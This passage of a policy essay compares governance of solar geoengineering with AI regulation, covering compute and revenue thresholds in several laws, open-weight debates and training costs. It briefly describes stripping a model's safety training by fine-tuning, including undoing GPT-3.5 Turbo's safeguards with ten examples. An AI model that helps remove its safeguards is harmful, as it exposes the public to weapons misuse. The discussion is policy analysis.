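After building the fleet, the operator has to keep flying it, because the droplets fall out of the air and must be replaced. Every other government therefore has years to stop the flights. The legal scholar Edward Parson argued in 2014 that people who worry about rogue deployment focus too narrowly on money. To change the climate enough to matter, an actor would also need to control territory, have standing in the world and be able to defend a continuing operation, including by deterring military attack. A large fleet would be hard to hide and easy to bomb. Horton suggested in 2011 that opponents could also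 cancel the cooling, for example by releasing fluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Weitzman's model assumes that nobody can cancel the cooling.

Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could persist against strong opposition. After adjusting for local prices, they put China's economy at about $33 trillion in 2023, the United States' at $27 trillion and India's, the next largest, at $13 trillion. The United States spent $916 billion on defence that year, China $269 billion and Russia $109 billion.

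India illustrates this gap. Its drug industry, a major exporter, relies on Chinese ingredients that Beijing could cut off with little harm to itself. Its armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly relies on China. Its digital systems are vulnerable to American and Chinese hackers. Horton and colleagues think India would almost certainly have to give up a programme that both superpowers opposed. If both supported a programme, nobody else could prevent it. They think the result would be unpredictable if the superpowers disagreed, and they worry that the dispute could contribute to a war.

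SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, also by Horton, argues that a government that could deploy alone usually would not want to. The benefits of cooling would take years to appear and the whole world would share them, while sanctions or military strikes would come quickly and fall on the country responsible. Horton therefore expects a government that wanted cooling to look for partners, and suggests that other countries could strengthen this incentive by agreeing on a joint response to rogue deployment and announcing it in advance.

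Horton and colleagues offer three Cold War cases as evidence that superpowers decide such matters. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead after Argentina, Chile and Australia dropped their objections to the terms. The two superpowers disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt of needles, but the United States released them anyway in 1963 and the Soviet Union did not carry out its threat. In the same year the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in time every other nuclear state stopped too.

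The nuclear case offers only limited support. France announced an end to atmospheric tests only in 1974, and China stopped in 1980, so two states much weaker than the superpowers held out for 11 and 17 years. American technical help with underground testing also seems to have made it easier for them to stop. Nobody has a similar substitute to offer a country that wants a cooler climate, and a stratospheric programme that lasted 11 years would have altered the world's weather throughout that time. The cases make it plausible that superpower opposition eventually succeeds, but they don't show that it succeeds quickly, and none of them involves a private actor.

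Later work is divided, but neither position gives much reason to worry about a startup. The finding on rogue players that Harvard's Salata Institute reported in November 2026 agrees with Horton and colleagues. In the same month, *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) treated deployment by a single climate-vulnerable country as a credible threat that might lead other countries to organise a joint programme first. Both could be right, because a threat can change what other governments do even if the country making it could not have sustained the programme, and because India is both exposed to warming and on the list of ten.

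The United States and China are also paying more attention now. Horton and colleagues wrote that neither country had an official position on solar geoengineering and that policymakers in both seemed to know little about it. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both governments had begun to frame changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security, just as private capital was moving into the field. That should make a large private programme even harder.

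### Starting small

All of this concerns large programmes that run for decades, and Horton and colleagues say that smaller ones might be different. An operator could release enough material to have a measurable effect worldwide but little enough to deny causing significant harm to any other country, which is the usual threshold in international law. Any of the ten states could start such a programme. The superpowers might not bother to stop it, and once it was under way, other governments might find the next step easier to accept or turn against the whole idea.

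Almost anyone with enough money could carry out a smaller release. SRM360 describes a stunt in which someone spends about $30 million to modify a business jet and release five tonnes of sulfur dioxide, to force the subject onto the international agenda. That would be 50 times what Make Sunsets had released in total, but about a millionth of what substantial cooling requires. None of the obstacles above would prevent it. Suitable jets already exist, a single flight would end before any government could impose sanctions, and the person responsible would not need to defend a base.

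Many small acts could in theory add up. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner considered a programme in which private groups launch large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. It would need no special aircraft and have no central base to attack, so most of the argument about fleets and superpowers would not apply. But it would need millions of participants if each operated at Make Sunsets' scale, and a government that objected would have plenty of time to notice them. In the climate case, a rule on large actors would therefore probably cover nearly all of the physical danger, but it would miss acts whose importance is political.

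### Why AI rules follow size

People who want AI law to concentrate on large developers reason in much the same way. They argue that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the models that took the most computation to train, and that a small lab's weaker model adds little further risk. On this view, regulators worried about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could escape its developer's control, should focus on the largest training runs.

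Those runs also need something comparable to the fleet of aircraft. Several laws use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' agreement would let a small group keep 16 H100 chips, which would take about 500 years to reach that threshold. A company with 25,000 of the same chips would take about four months. The company would have to buy or rent the chips from a small number of suppliers, house them in a building with a very large electricity supply, and employ people who know how to run them. A government could intervene at any of these points or during the four months of training. Both halves of the climate argument therefore apply, at least to training, because few actors have the means and those that do need enough time for others to stop them.

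Regulating large actors is also more practical. A regulator would need about 900 inspectors for a year to spend one working day on each of Hugging Face's 200,000 text-generation models, and most of the models would be harmless. The same inspectors could examine the few dozen largest models thoroughly.

Complying with rules can also take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that writing a safety plan, testing models against it and paying lawyers costs $1 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half the revenue of one that earns $2 million. The large company might even welcome the rule, because it would keep competitors out. This is a good argument against giving small firms the same duties as large ones, but a much weaker one against giving them any duties, since a firm could fill in a one-page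 form or run a standard test for very little money.

### Where the laws draw the line

Most current AI safety law follows this approach. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

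A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

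A startup can raise a billion dollars and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. New York's original test, based on spending, would have covered that startup, but the new test, based on revenue, would not. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is, so a law that relies on it gives up some safety to protect young companies.

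Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers because it has no revenue test and its thresholds are lower. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The model with 7 billion weights described earlier, at 8 × 10²² FLOP, is just below that threshold. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes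 that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European rules also cover people who modify somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's computation should instead use a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The one-third rule is the Commission's interpretation and not part of the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

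### A ten-person firm

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with a trillion weights on 40 trillion fragments of text. This takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model is above every threshold. The company publishes the weights. A firm with ten employees and $3 million in revenue downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 100 million fragments to make an assistant for chemists. The firm's customers have complained that the original refuses too many ordinary questions, so the firm trains its version to refuse far less and uploads it for anyone to use.

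The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/400,000 of the original computation. The firm could finish in less than two hours with 256 rented H100s.

| Law | Duties of the company that trained the original | Duties of the ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish information about the model, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
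| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar duties, and an annual independent audit from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Document and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | None for the model, though some may apply to products that use it |

On the most natural reading of California's SB 53, the firm escapes the law's duties because a person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the original company's computation does not count toward the firm's total. In Europe, the firm would become a provider of the model only if it used more than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 130,000 times what it used. If it also runs the assistant as a chatbot for European customers, it has to make clear that they are talking to a machine. It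 would have much heavier duties if it sold the model for a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These duties depend on what the product is for, so the firm does not take on any of them by weakening the safeguards.

So nobody has to test whether the altered model will now explain how to make a nerve agent, warn the people who download it that its safeguards are weaker, or record what the firm changed. If someone uses it to hurt people, the original company might have to report the incident, but only if it finds out, and it can't monitor a copy that runs on a stranger's computer. No duty applies before the harm, although the firm that altered the model could face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation afterwards under ordinary law.

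The gap grows if the original model is smaller. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. A company that published a new model of that size would have no duties under that law, however large its revenue. In Europe the model would be below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Act also exempts most open-weight models below that threshold from much of the documentation. The company would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but these requirements have little to do with chemical weapons.

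Better algorithms will also weaken these thresholds, as they would the limits in Scher and colleagues' agreement. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more laws. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

A defender of the large-actor view does not have to accept that the gap calls for rules on small firms. The original company published the weights knowing that somebody would probably weaken the safeguards. A law could require the company to test its model with the safeguards removed and to publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. That would put the duty on one large actor instead of thousands of small ones.

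California came close to doing this in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that their models, including versions fine-tuned by others, would not cause critical harm. Responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Opponents objected that no company could answer for what strangers did with its model, and that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

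The opponents were probably right that such a duty would lead to fewer open-weight models. A company whose model was dangerous without its safeguards would have to keep its weights private. Whether that restriction is justified depends on how dangerous the model is, and it probably would not have been justified for most models published so far. But the climate argument for leaving small actors alone relies on their needing a fleet and years of uninterrupted flying. The ten-person firm needed only two hours of rented computing and a model that somebody else had built, so exempting it is safe only if the rule on the original developer is strict.

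## The view that early bans do more harm than good

A strict rule on companies that publish weights would keep some models private. Supporters of a third view think governments should be slow to make such rules, and even slower to ban a technology before anyone has measured its harms. They argue that restrictions mostly bind people who were already careful, while careless people carry on. They also argue that experiments and open publication produce knowledge that governments need to write good rules and defenders need to respond to misuse. Most would still require scientists and developers to disclose their work, submit to outside review and answer for any harm.

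### The balloon that never flew

The case they cite most often is SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment), which Harvard researchers led by the chemist Frank Keutsch and the physicist David Keith first proposed in 2014. A balloon would lift instruments to about 20 km, release a small plume of calcium carbonate, and measure how the particles spread and how the air's chemistry changed. According to the Salata Institute's *Frank Keutsch's case for cautious curiosity on climate intervention* (2025), the plan was to release about a kilogram, and Keutsch compares the experiment to watching a drop of ink spread through an Olympic swimming pool.

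In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent committee to advise on whether the experiment should go ahead. A former chair recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the members started from scratch, drawing on existing experience. They wrote procedures for reviewing safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance and public engagement.

The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight would only test the platform's winch, propellers and communications. The Keutsch Group explained that the balloon would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them, and estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of Sweden and neighbouring countries, joined Swedish environmental organisations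 in asking for the flight to be cancelled. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences, and objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. These reasons had little to do with the balloon itself. The climate activist Greta Thunberg also criticised the project.

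At the end of March 2021, the committee recommended suspending the flight (Temple, 2021, *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden*). The team agreed, and the platform never flew. Keith left for the University of Chicago in 2023. Harvard says the team decided to suspend the whole project in August of that year, while the committee put the decision in late 2023.

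The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) published its closing statement on 18 March 2024, the day Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

No government had banned Harvard's geoengineering experiment when it ended, and the people involved explain the ending differently. Keutsch said in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* that it was time to pursue other research. Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists in an interview with Frumkin and Peng for *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*. Jinnah and Dove (2025) mention technical problems as well as public engagement in *Solar radiation management*.

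Make Sunsets began launching balloons in 2022, the year after Harvard's team called off the Swedish flight. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulfur dioxide since February 2023, and classes the launches as non-scientific. The average load, a little under 0.9 kg per balloon, is roughly what Harvard's experiment would have released. Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, told Temple (2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*) that responsible researchers holding back "gives ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas".

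The contrast between Harvard and Iseman is real, but it doesn't show that Harvard's withdrawal made it easier for anyone else to act. Iseman got the idea from a novel, and there is no sign that he would have held back if SCoPEx had flown. Harvard stopped because of public pressure and a review that it had set up itself, so its withdrawal isn't a clear example of a ban either. The only formal ban in this case was Mexico's. It did affect Iseman's careless firm, but the firm then moved to the United States.

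A second cancelled experiment suggests that Harvard was vulnerable because it depended on institutions, not because it was careful. In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the particles spread. The organisers had checked that the work was legal but kept the details quiet until it started. The city council stopped it, even though independent studies found no harm to health or the environment, according to Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. Both projects had a university behind them and needed a fixed site that somebody else could close, whereas Make Sunsets can launch from a van. Restrictions therefore seem to reach actors who depend on institutions, and these are often, but not always, the careful ones.

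This may still teach researchers to be less open about their work. Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the SCoPEx committee and founded DSG, reports that some scientists now wonder whether they should be, and she fears that research will move to private companies or militaries. *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (Talati, 2024) argues that Harvard created the committee too late, when the experiment was already designed and the team expected to fly it in the United States. She does not conclude that review is hopeless. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded 22 solar geoengineering projects, including five small outdoor experiments, with an independent oversight committee.

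### Who loses when research stops

Small outdoor experiments can measure things that computer models only approximate, such as how particles clump and spread, and they can show that an idea doesn't work. Without them, a government would have less evidence for deciding whether to deploy, or how to respond if someone else does. Jinnah and Dove add that a very restrictive ban could cut off public research money and international cooperation, and so widen the gap between the few rich countries that have experts and the poorer ones most exposed to climate change. One programme, the Degrees Initiative, has supported more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries.

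However, many of the governments that would supposedly lose out have asked for restrictions. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in August 2023. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, the African Group said that the technology might pose existential risks, but it also proposed a scientific consultative group with balanced regional representation. The African Group apparently wanted to learn about solar geoengineering without developing it, and it isn't clear that outdoor experiments can provide that knowledge without also advancing the technology.

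### The July 2026 letter

The same argument arose over AI in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could sanction Chinese labs that publish such models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both mostly offer closed models. More than 270 organisations eventually signed, including Amazon, SpaceX, Hugging Face and many startups, but Anthropic did not.

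Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that a ban is still the wrong response because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses first. They add that outsiders can examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that only its owner can see, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a single breach or failure can affect everyone. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", along with public money for computing and shared datasets.

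Many opponents of early bans would profit if open models remained available. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that run these models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and startups save money by not paying for closed models. Companies that favor restrictions also have commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among critics who warned that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

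Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also made the argument about careful and careless actors, saying that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt from testing.

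Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' case is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. This difference is a good reason to test open models for particular dangers instead of applying a single rule to all of them.

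### The limits of the argument about careless actors

A made-up example shows why people find the argument about careless actors persuasive. Suppose 990 careful people and 10 careless ones each fine-tune a model. Each careful person has a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, and each careless person has a one in 100 chance. The expected number of serious harms is about 0.11. A ban that stops 95% of the careful people and 10% of the careless ones prevents 94% of the fine-tuning but reduces the expected harm by only 18%.

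The result is very different if the careless people depend on a careful one. Make Sunsets needed nothing from Harvard, but a person who strips the safeguards from a model needs its weights, usually from a company that spent a lot of money and put some effort into safety. If that company doesn't publish the weights, none of the 1,000 people can use its model. They could switch to another company's, so the benefit depends on whether a comparable model is already public. SCoPEx is therefore a reasonable precedent for rules on fine-tuners but a poor one for rules on the first release of a very capable model.

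In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that if governments restrict open weights without providing an alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can watch them. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Poorer countries would suffer most, because only 30 countries host public cloud centres with chips suited to AI, and open models let the others adapt AI systems instead of training their own.

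Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how much risk remains after they do. Even if smuggling is common, most would-be users may still be unable to get chips. Gomes also notes that closed models are vulnerable to fine-tuning, since researchers once undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect what customers upload and close the loophole for everyone, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

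Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware instead of restricting weights. Chips would keep verifiable records of training and block large jobs that nobody had vouched for. This might work for big training runs, but it would do much less about small models that people run on ordinary computers, which he describes as a growing part of the problem. It would also take years to replace the chips already in use.

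### Evidence before restriction

Brooks makes a broader case against precaution in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He thinks regulators should consider how confident they are in a risk estimate, as well as how likely and how bad the harm would be. In his view, powerful open models should be legal by default, and a government should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. He also objects to exemptions for small models, because once an open model crosses the threshold, its developer may suddenly face uncertain liability for what strangers do with it. A closed developer can comply more easily because it keeps control of its model.

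Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. He was judging the models of the time, and open models such as Kimi K3 have since come close to the frontier. Under his rule, a regulator who waits for high confidence may also wait too long, because the most convincing evidence that a new and more capable model is dangerous would be an actual disaster. Brooks partly addresses this by accepting that developers could be required to obtain outside evaluations before release.

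### What would replace a ban

In climate research, the mildest alternative is a public registry where scientists list their experiments. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) discussed a registry and a code of conduct for American research. DSG, the American Geophysical Union and two other organisations are now developing both through a voluntary platform, described in DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*.

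A funder can go further by releasing money in stages. British research councils did this with SPICE, an earlier project that planned to pump a small amount of water through a hose attached to a balloon. The councils would pay for the outdoor test only after a panel advised that the team had met five criteria, including safety, public communication and engagement. The project's leader cancelled the test, partly because of concerns about a patent.

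Scientific and ethics advisers to the European Commission proposed a compromise in 2024, a European moratorium on deployment that would exempt responsible outdoor research and come up for regular review. Such a rule could have allowed SCoPEx while forbidding Make Sunsets, so the choice between a ban and research is less stark than either side sometimes suggests.

The AI proposals are similar. Brooks would have frontier developers share outside evaluations with government institutes and document why they decided to release a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes making tiered release a common standard, with some weights available only to verified users. Both articles also discuss safeguards that others could apply. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully, and suppliers could control the ingredients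 of dangerous weapons.

Gomes also proposes legal liability for people who deploy modified models or cause foreseeable harm. This would give the ten-person firm with its chemistry assistant a reason to test its changes, although the firm could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

### How open-source developers changed a California bill

Small developers can sometimes get a badly designed rule changed without defeating it. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which became law in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple or Microsoft can do that, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for code they had merely contributed to somebody else's product.

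Open-source organisations, developers and users objected, and legislators responded with a revised bill, AB 1856. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the bill covers complete consumer products rather than their components, and that it no longer treats people as operating-system providers if their licence lets anyone copy, redistribute and modify the software. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that people's duties should match what they know and control, and warns that small projects often lack the lawyers and engineers to make such arguments.

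Under this principle, publishers of model weights still have some duties. A developer has complete control over a model before uploading it and none afterwards, so Slater's test counts in favour of making the developer test the model before release and against making it monitor every user. Exempting a dangerous model from safety tests could also do the public far more harm than the little done by exempting a volunteer's operating system from age checks.

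### Disclosure without enforcement

The voluntary alternatives have the same weakness as bans, because careful actors are the most likely to take part. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. A voluntary standard would have made OpenAI's tests more credible, but it would not have required DeepSeek or Alibaba to run any.

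Compulsory disclosure is not always enough either. Make Sunsets reports to the American weather agency every year and continues to launch. Stardust has its own code of conduct, but Talati complained in 2025 that the company had no outside oversight and had published no peer-reviewed research. She wants a system that enforces standards as well as setting them. Britain's oversight committee, on which she sits, has authority only over research funded by the British funding agency, and a startup with private investors doesn't need that funding.

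A more serious objection is that public scrutiny begins only after release. Publishing a model lets thousands of people look for its faults, but if they find that it can help make a biological weapon, the developer can no longer recall the weights. Özcan and colleagues worry that people may recognise the danger only after a major misuse, and that the public might then turn against open models altogether. Supporters of openness therefore have their own reason to want testing before release.

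Mandatory testing again raises the question of whether developers should need permission to release a model, because a developer that only has to publish its results can still release one that failed. Amodei hopes that even China might cooperate on tests for biological weapons, since it would also be a victim of such weapons. Without that cooperation, a test required only in America would mainly affect the developers who were already most willing to take one.

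## How much one small actor can do, and whether it can be undone

How strict a test or permit should be depends on how much harm a small actor could do without one and whether anyone could repair that harm. For climate interventions, the size of the effect is fairly easy to estimate, because the cooling depends mainly on how many tonnes of material reach the stratosphere each year.

### A hundred million balloons

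In 2019, Reynolds and Wagner estimated, fairly generously, what private balloonists could achieve. Hobbyists had already launched balloons that cost $25–50 and could carry 5–10 kg to more than 20 km. If people launched 100 million of these in a year, each with 10 kg of sulfur dioxide, a million tonnes would reach the stratosphere and the Earth would cool by about 0.1°C. At $5 per kilogram, this would cost about $5 billion a year. Reynolds and Wagner estimated that delivery by specially built aircraft would cost about $1.40 per kilogram, so balloons would be nearly four times as expensive.

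Make Sunsets' balloons carry much less than 10 kg. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* reports Iseman as saying that the largest hold under 2 kg. At that load, the firm would need more than 500 million flights a year for the same 0.1°C. The average load implied by SRM360, a little under 0.9 kg, would require about 1.1 billion. The climate scientist Jim Haywood gave Sustainable Brands a range of 100–500 grams per balloon, which would require at least two billion. The firm launched 147 balloons between February 2023 and April 2025, or roughly 70 a year. At that rate, 500 million flights would take about seven million years. By the same arithmetic, everything the firm has released so far would cool the Earth by about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

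The eruption of Mount Pinatubo offers a rough check on the figure of 0.1°C per million tonnes. Haywood said the eruption put nearly 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a time, which is only 0.025°C per million tons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a steady programme gets more cooling from each tonne than a single burst. Droplets from a large eruption grow bigger and fall sooner, and the oceans take years to respond fully. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* also uses 0.1°C per million tonnes for global releases at high altitude. But Reynolds and Wagner expected the full 0.1°C in the year after the launches, and a single year of ballooning would probably deliver less.

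Make Sunsets has claimed that $7 million of sulfur dioxide and $23 million of deployment costs could offset a year's new warming, according to Geoengineering Monitor, which says that no scientific evidence supports this. The world is warming by a little over 0.02°C a year, and offsetting that would take about 200,000 tonnes of the gas. To meet those figures, the firm would have to buy and deliver it for about 15 cents a kilogram, roughly a ninth of the estimate for aircraft that nobody has built.

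A balloon programme faces obstacles besides money. Reynolds and Wagner acknowledge that it would need more helium than the world now produces, although producers could extract more and balloonists could switch to hydrogen, which is harder to handle. The balloons might also do significant environmental damage. Someone would have to coordinate the launches, because badly placed or badly timed releases could be useless or make things worse. Reynolds and Wagner suggest an online platform that would match funders with launchers and tell the launchers when and where to release the balloons.

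Reynolds and Wagner conclude that large-scale balloon releases are speculative but technically possible, whereas SRM360 says that nobody could feasibly scale up Make Sunsets' method. Make Sunsets' record supports SRM360's view. Reynolds and Wagner wrote before the firm existed, and its balloons have carried less than a tenth of the load they assumed. If a balloon still costs $50 but lifts only 0.9 kg, lifting a million tonnes would cost more than $55 billion.

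It is also hard to see who would pay. Reynolds and Wagner point to the tens of thousands of people who spend $10–100 a year on carbon offsets. If 50,000 people each spent $100 on balloons at $5 per kilogram, they would lift 1,000 tonnes and cool the Earth by 0.0001°C. Raising $5 billion would take 50 million people paying $100 each. Reynolds and Wagner also consider groups that launch balloons as civil disobedience, to push governments into action or provoke a backlash, which could succeed without any measurable cooling. In another scenario, a country threatened by climate change secretly pays for the launches to avoid the penalties it would face for acting openly. The launchers would then have enough money, but they would no longer really be small actors.

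Aircraft would be cheaper per tonne than balloons, but they are even further out of reach for a startup. In *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, Smith (2020) put the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, and concluded that a programme with a substantial effect on the climate would be far beyond individuals, small states and other possible rogue actors. SRM360 similarly estimates that cooling the world by 1°C would take about 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, which would cost about $17 billion at $1.40 per kilogram. The same tonnage would cost $60 billion by balloon, even with 10 kg loads.

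The cheapest programme SRM360 describes that would have a real effect uses modified airliners, such as the Boeing 777, over the Arctic. About 2 million tonnes a year would cool the world by 0.1°C. Because each tonne would cool less, the side effects would be worse for the same amount of cooling. The planes and airbases would take at least a decade to prepare. SRM360 estimates the cost at about $3.5 billion a year by taking a tenth of the cost of a $35 billion programme. All the money Stardust has raised would pay for about eight days of the smaller programme.

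### What a training run costs

Small AI developers' costs also grow with the scale of what they attempt, but a modest budget gets them much further. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A training run of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Union starts to treat a model as general-purpose, therefore takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, costs a thousand times as much, or about $140 million.

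A price of $2 an hour for an H100 was too low by late 2026. The price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by the middle of October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two sources measure different things, which may account for part of the rise between them. The smaller run costs about $190,000 at $2.74 an hour and about $245,000 at $3.53, and the larger run costs about $190 million and $245 million.

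The table applies the $2.74 price to some of the models already described.

| Job | Computation (FLOP) | H100 hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist fine-tunes the 7-billion-weight model | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | Under $1 |
| The ten-person firm alters its chemistry model | 6 × 10²⁰ | 420 | $1,100 |
| A startup trains the 7-billion-weight model | 8 × 10²² | 56,000 | $150,000 |
| A company trains a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $7.6 million |
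| A company trains a model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $190 million |
| A company trains the trillion-weight model | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 170 million | $460 million |

These figures cover only the final run, not salaries, data, trial runs or failed attempts, which can be expensive for a team that hasn't trained a model before. But a developer who can rent newer chips may pay less.

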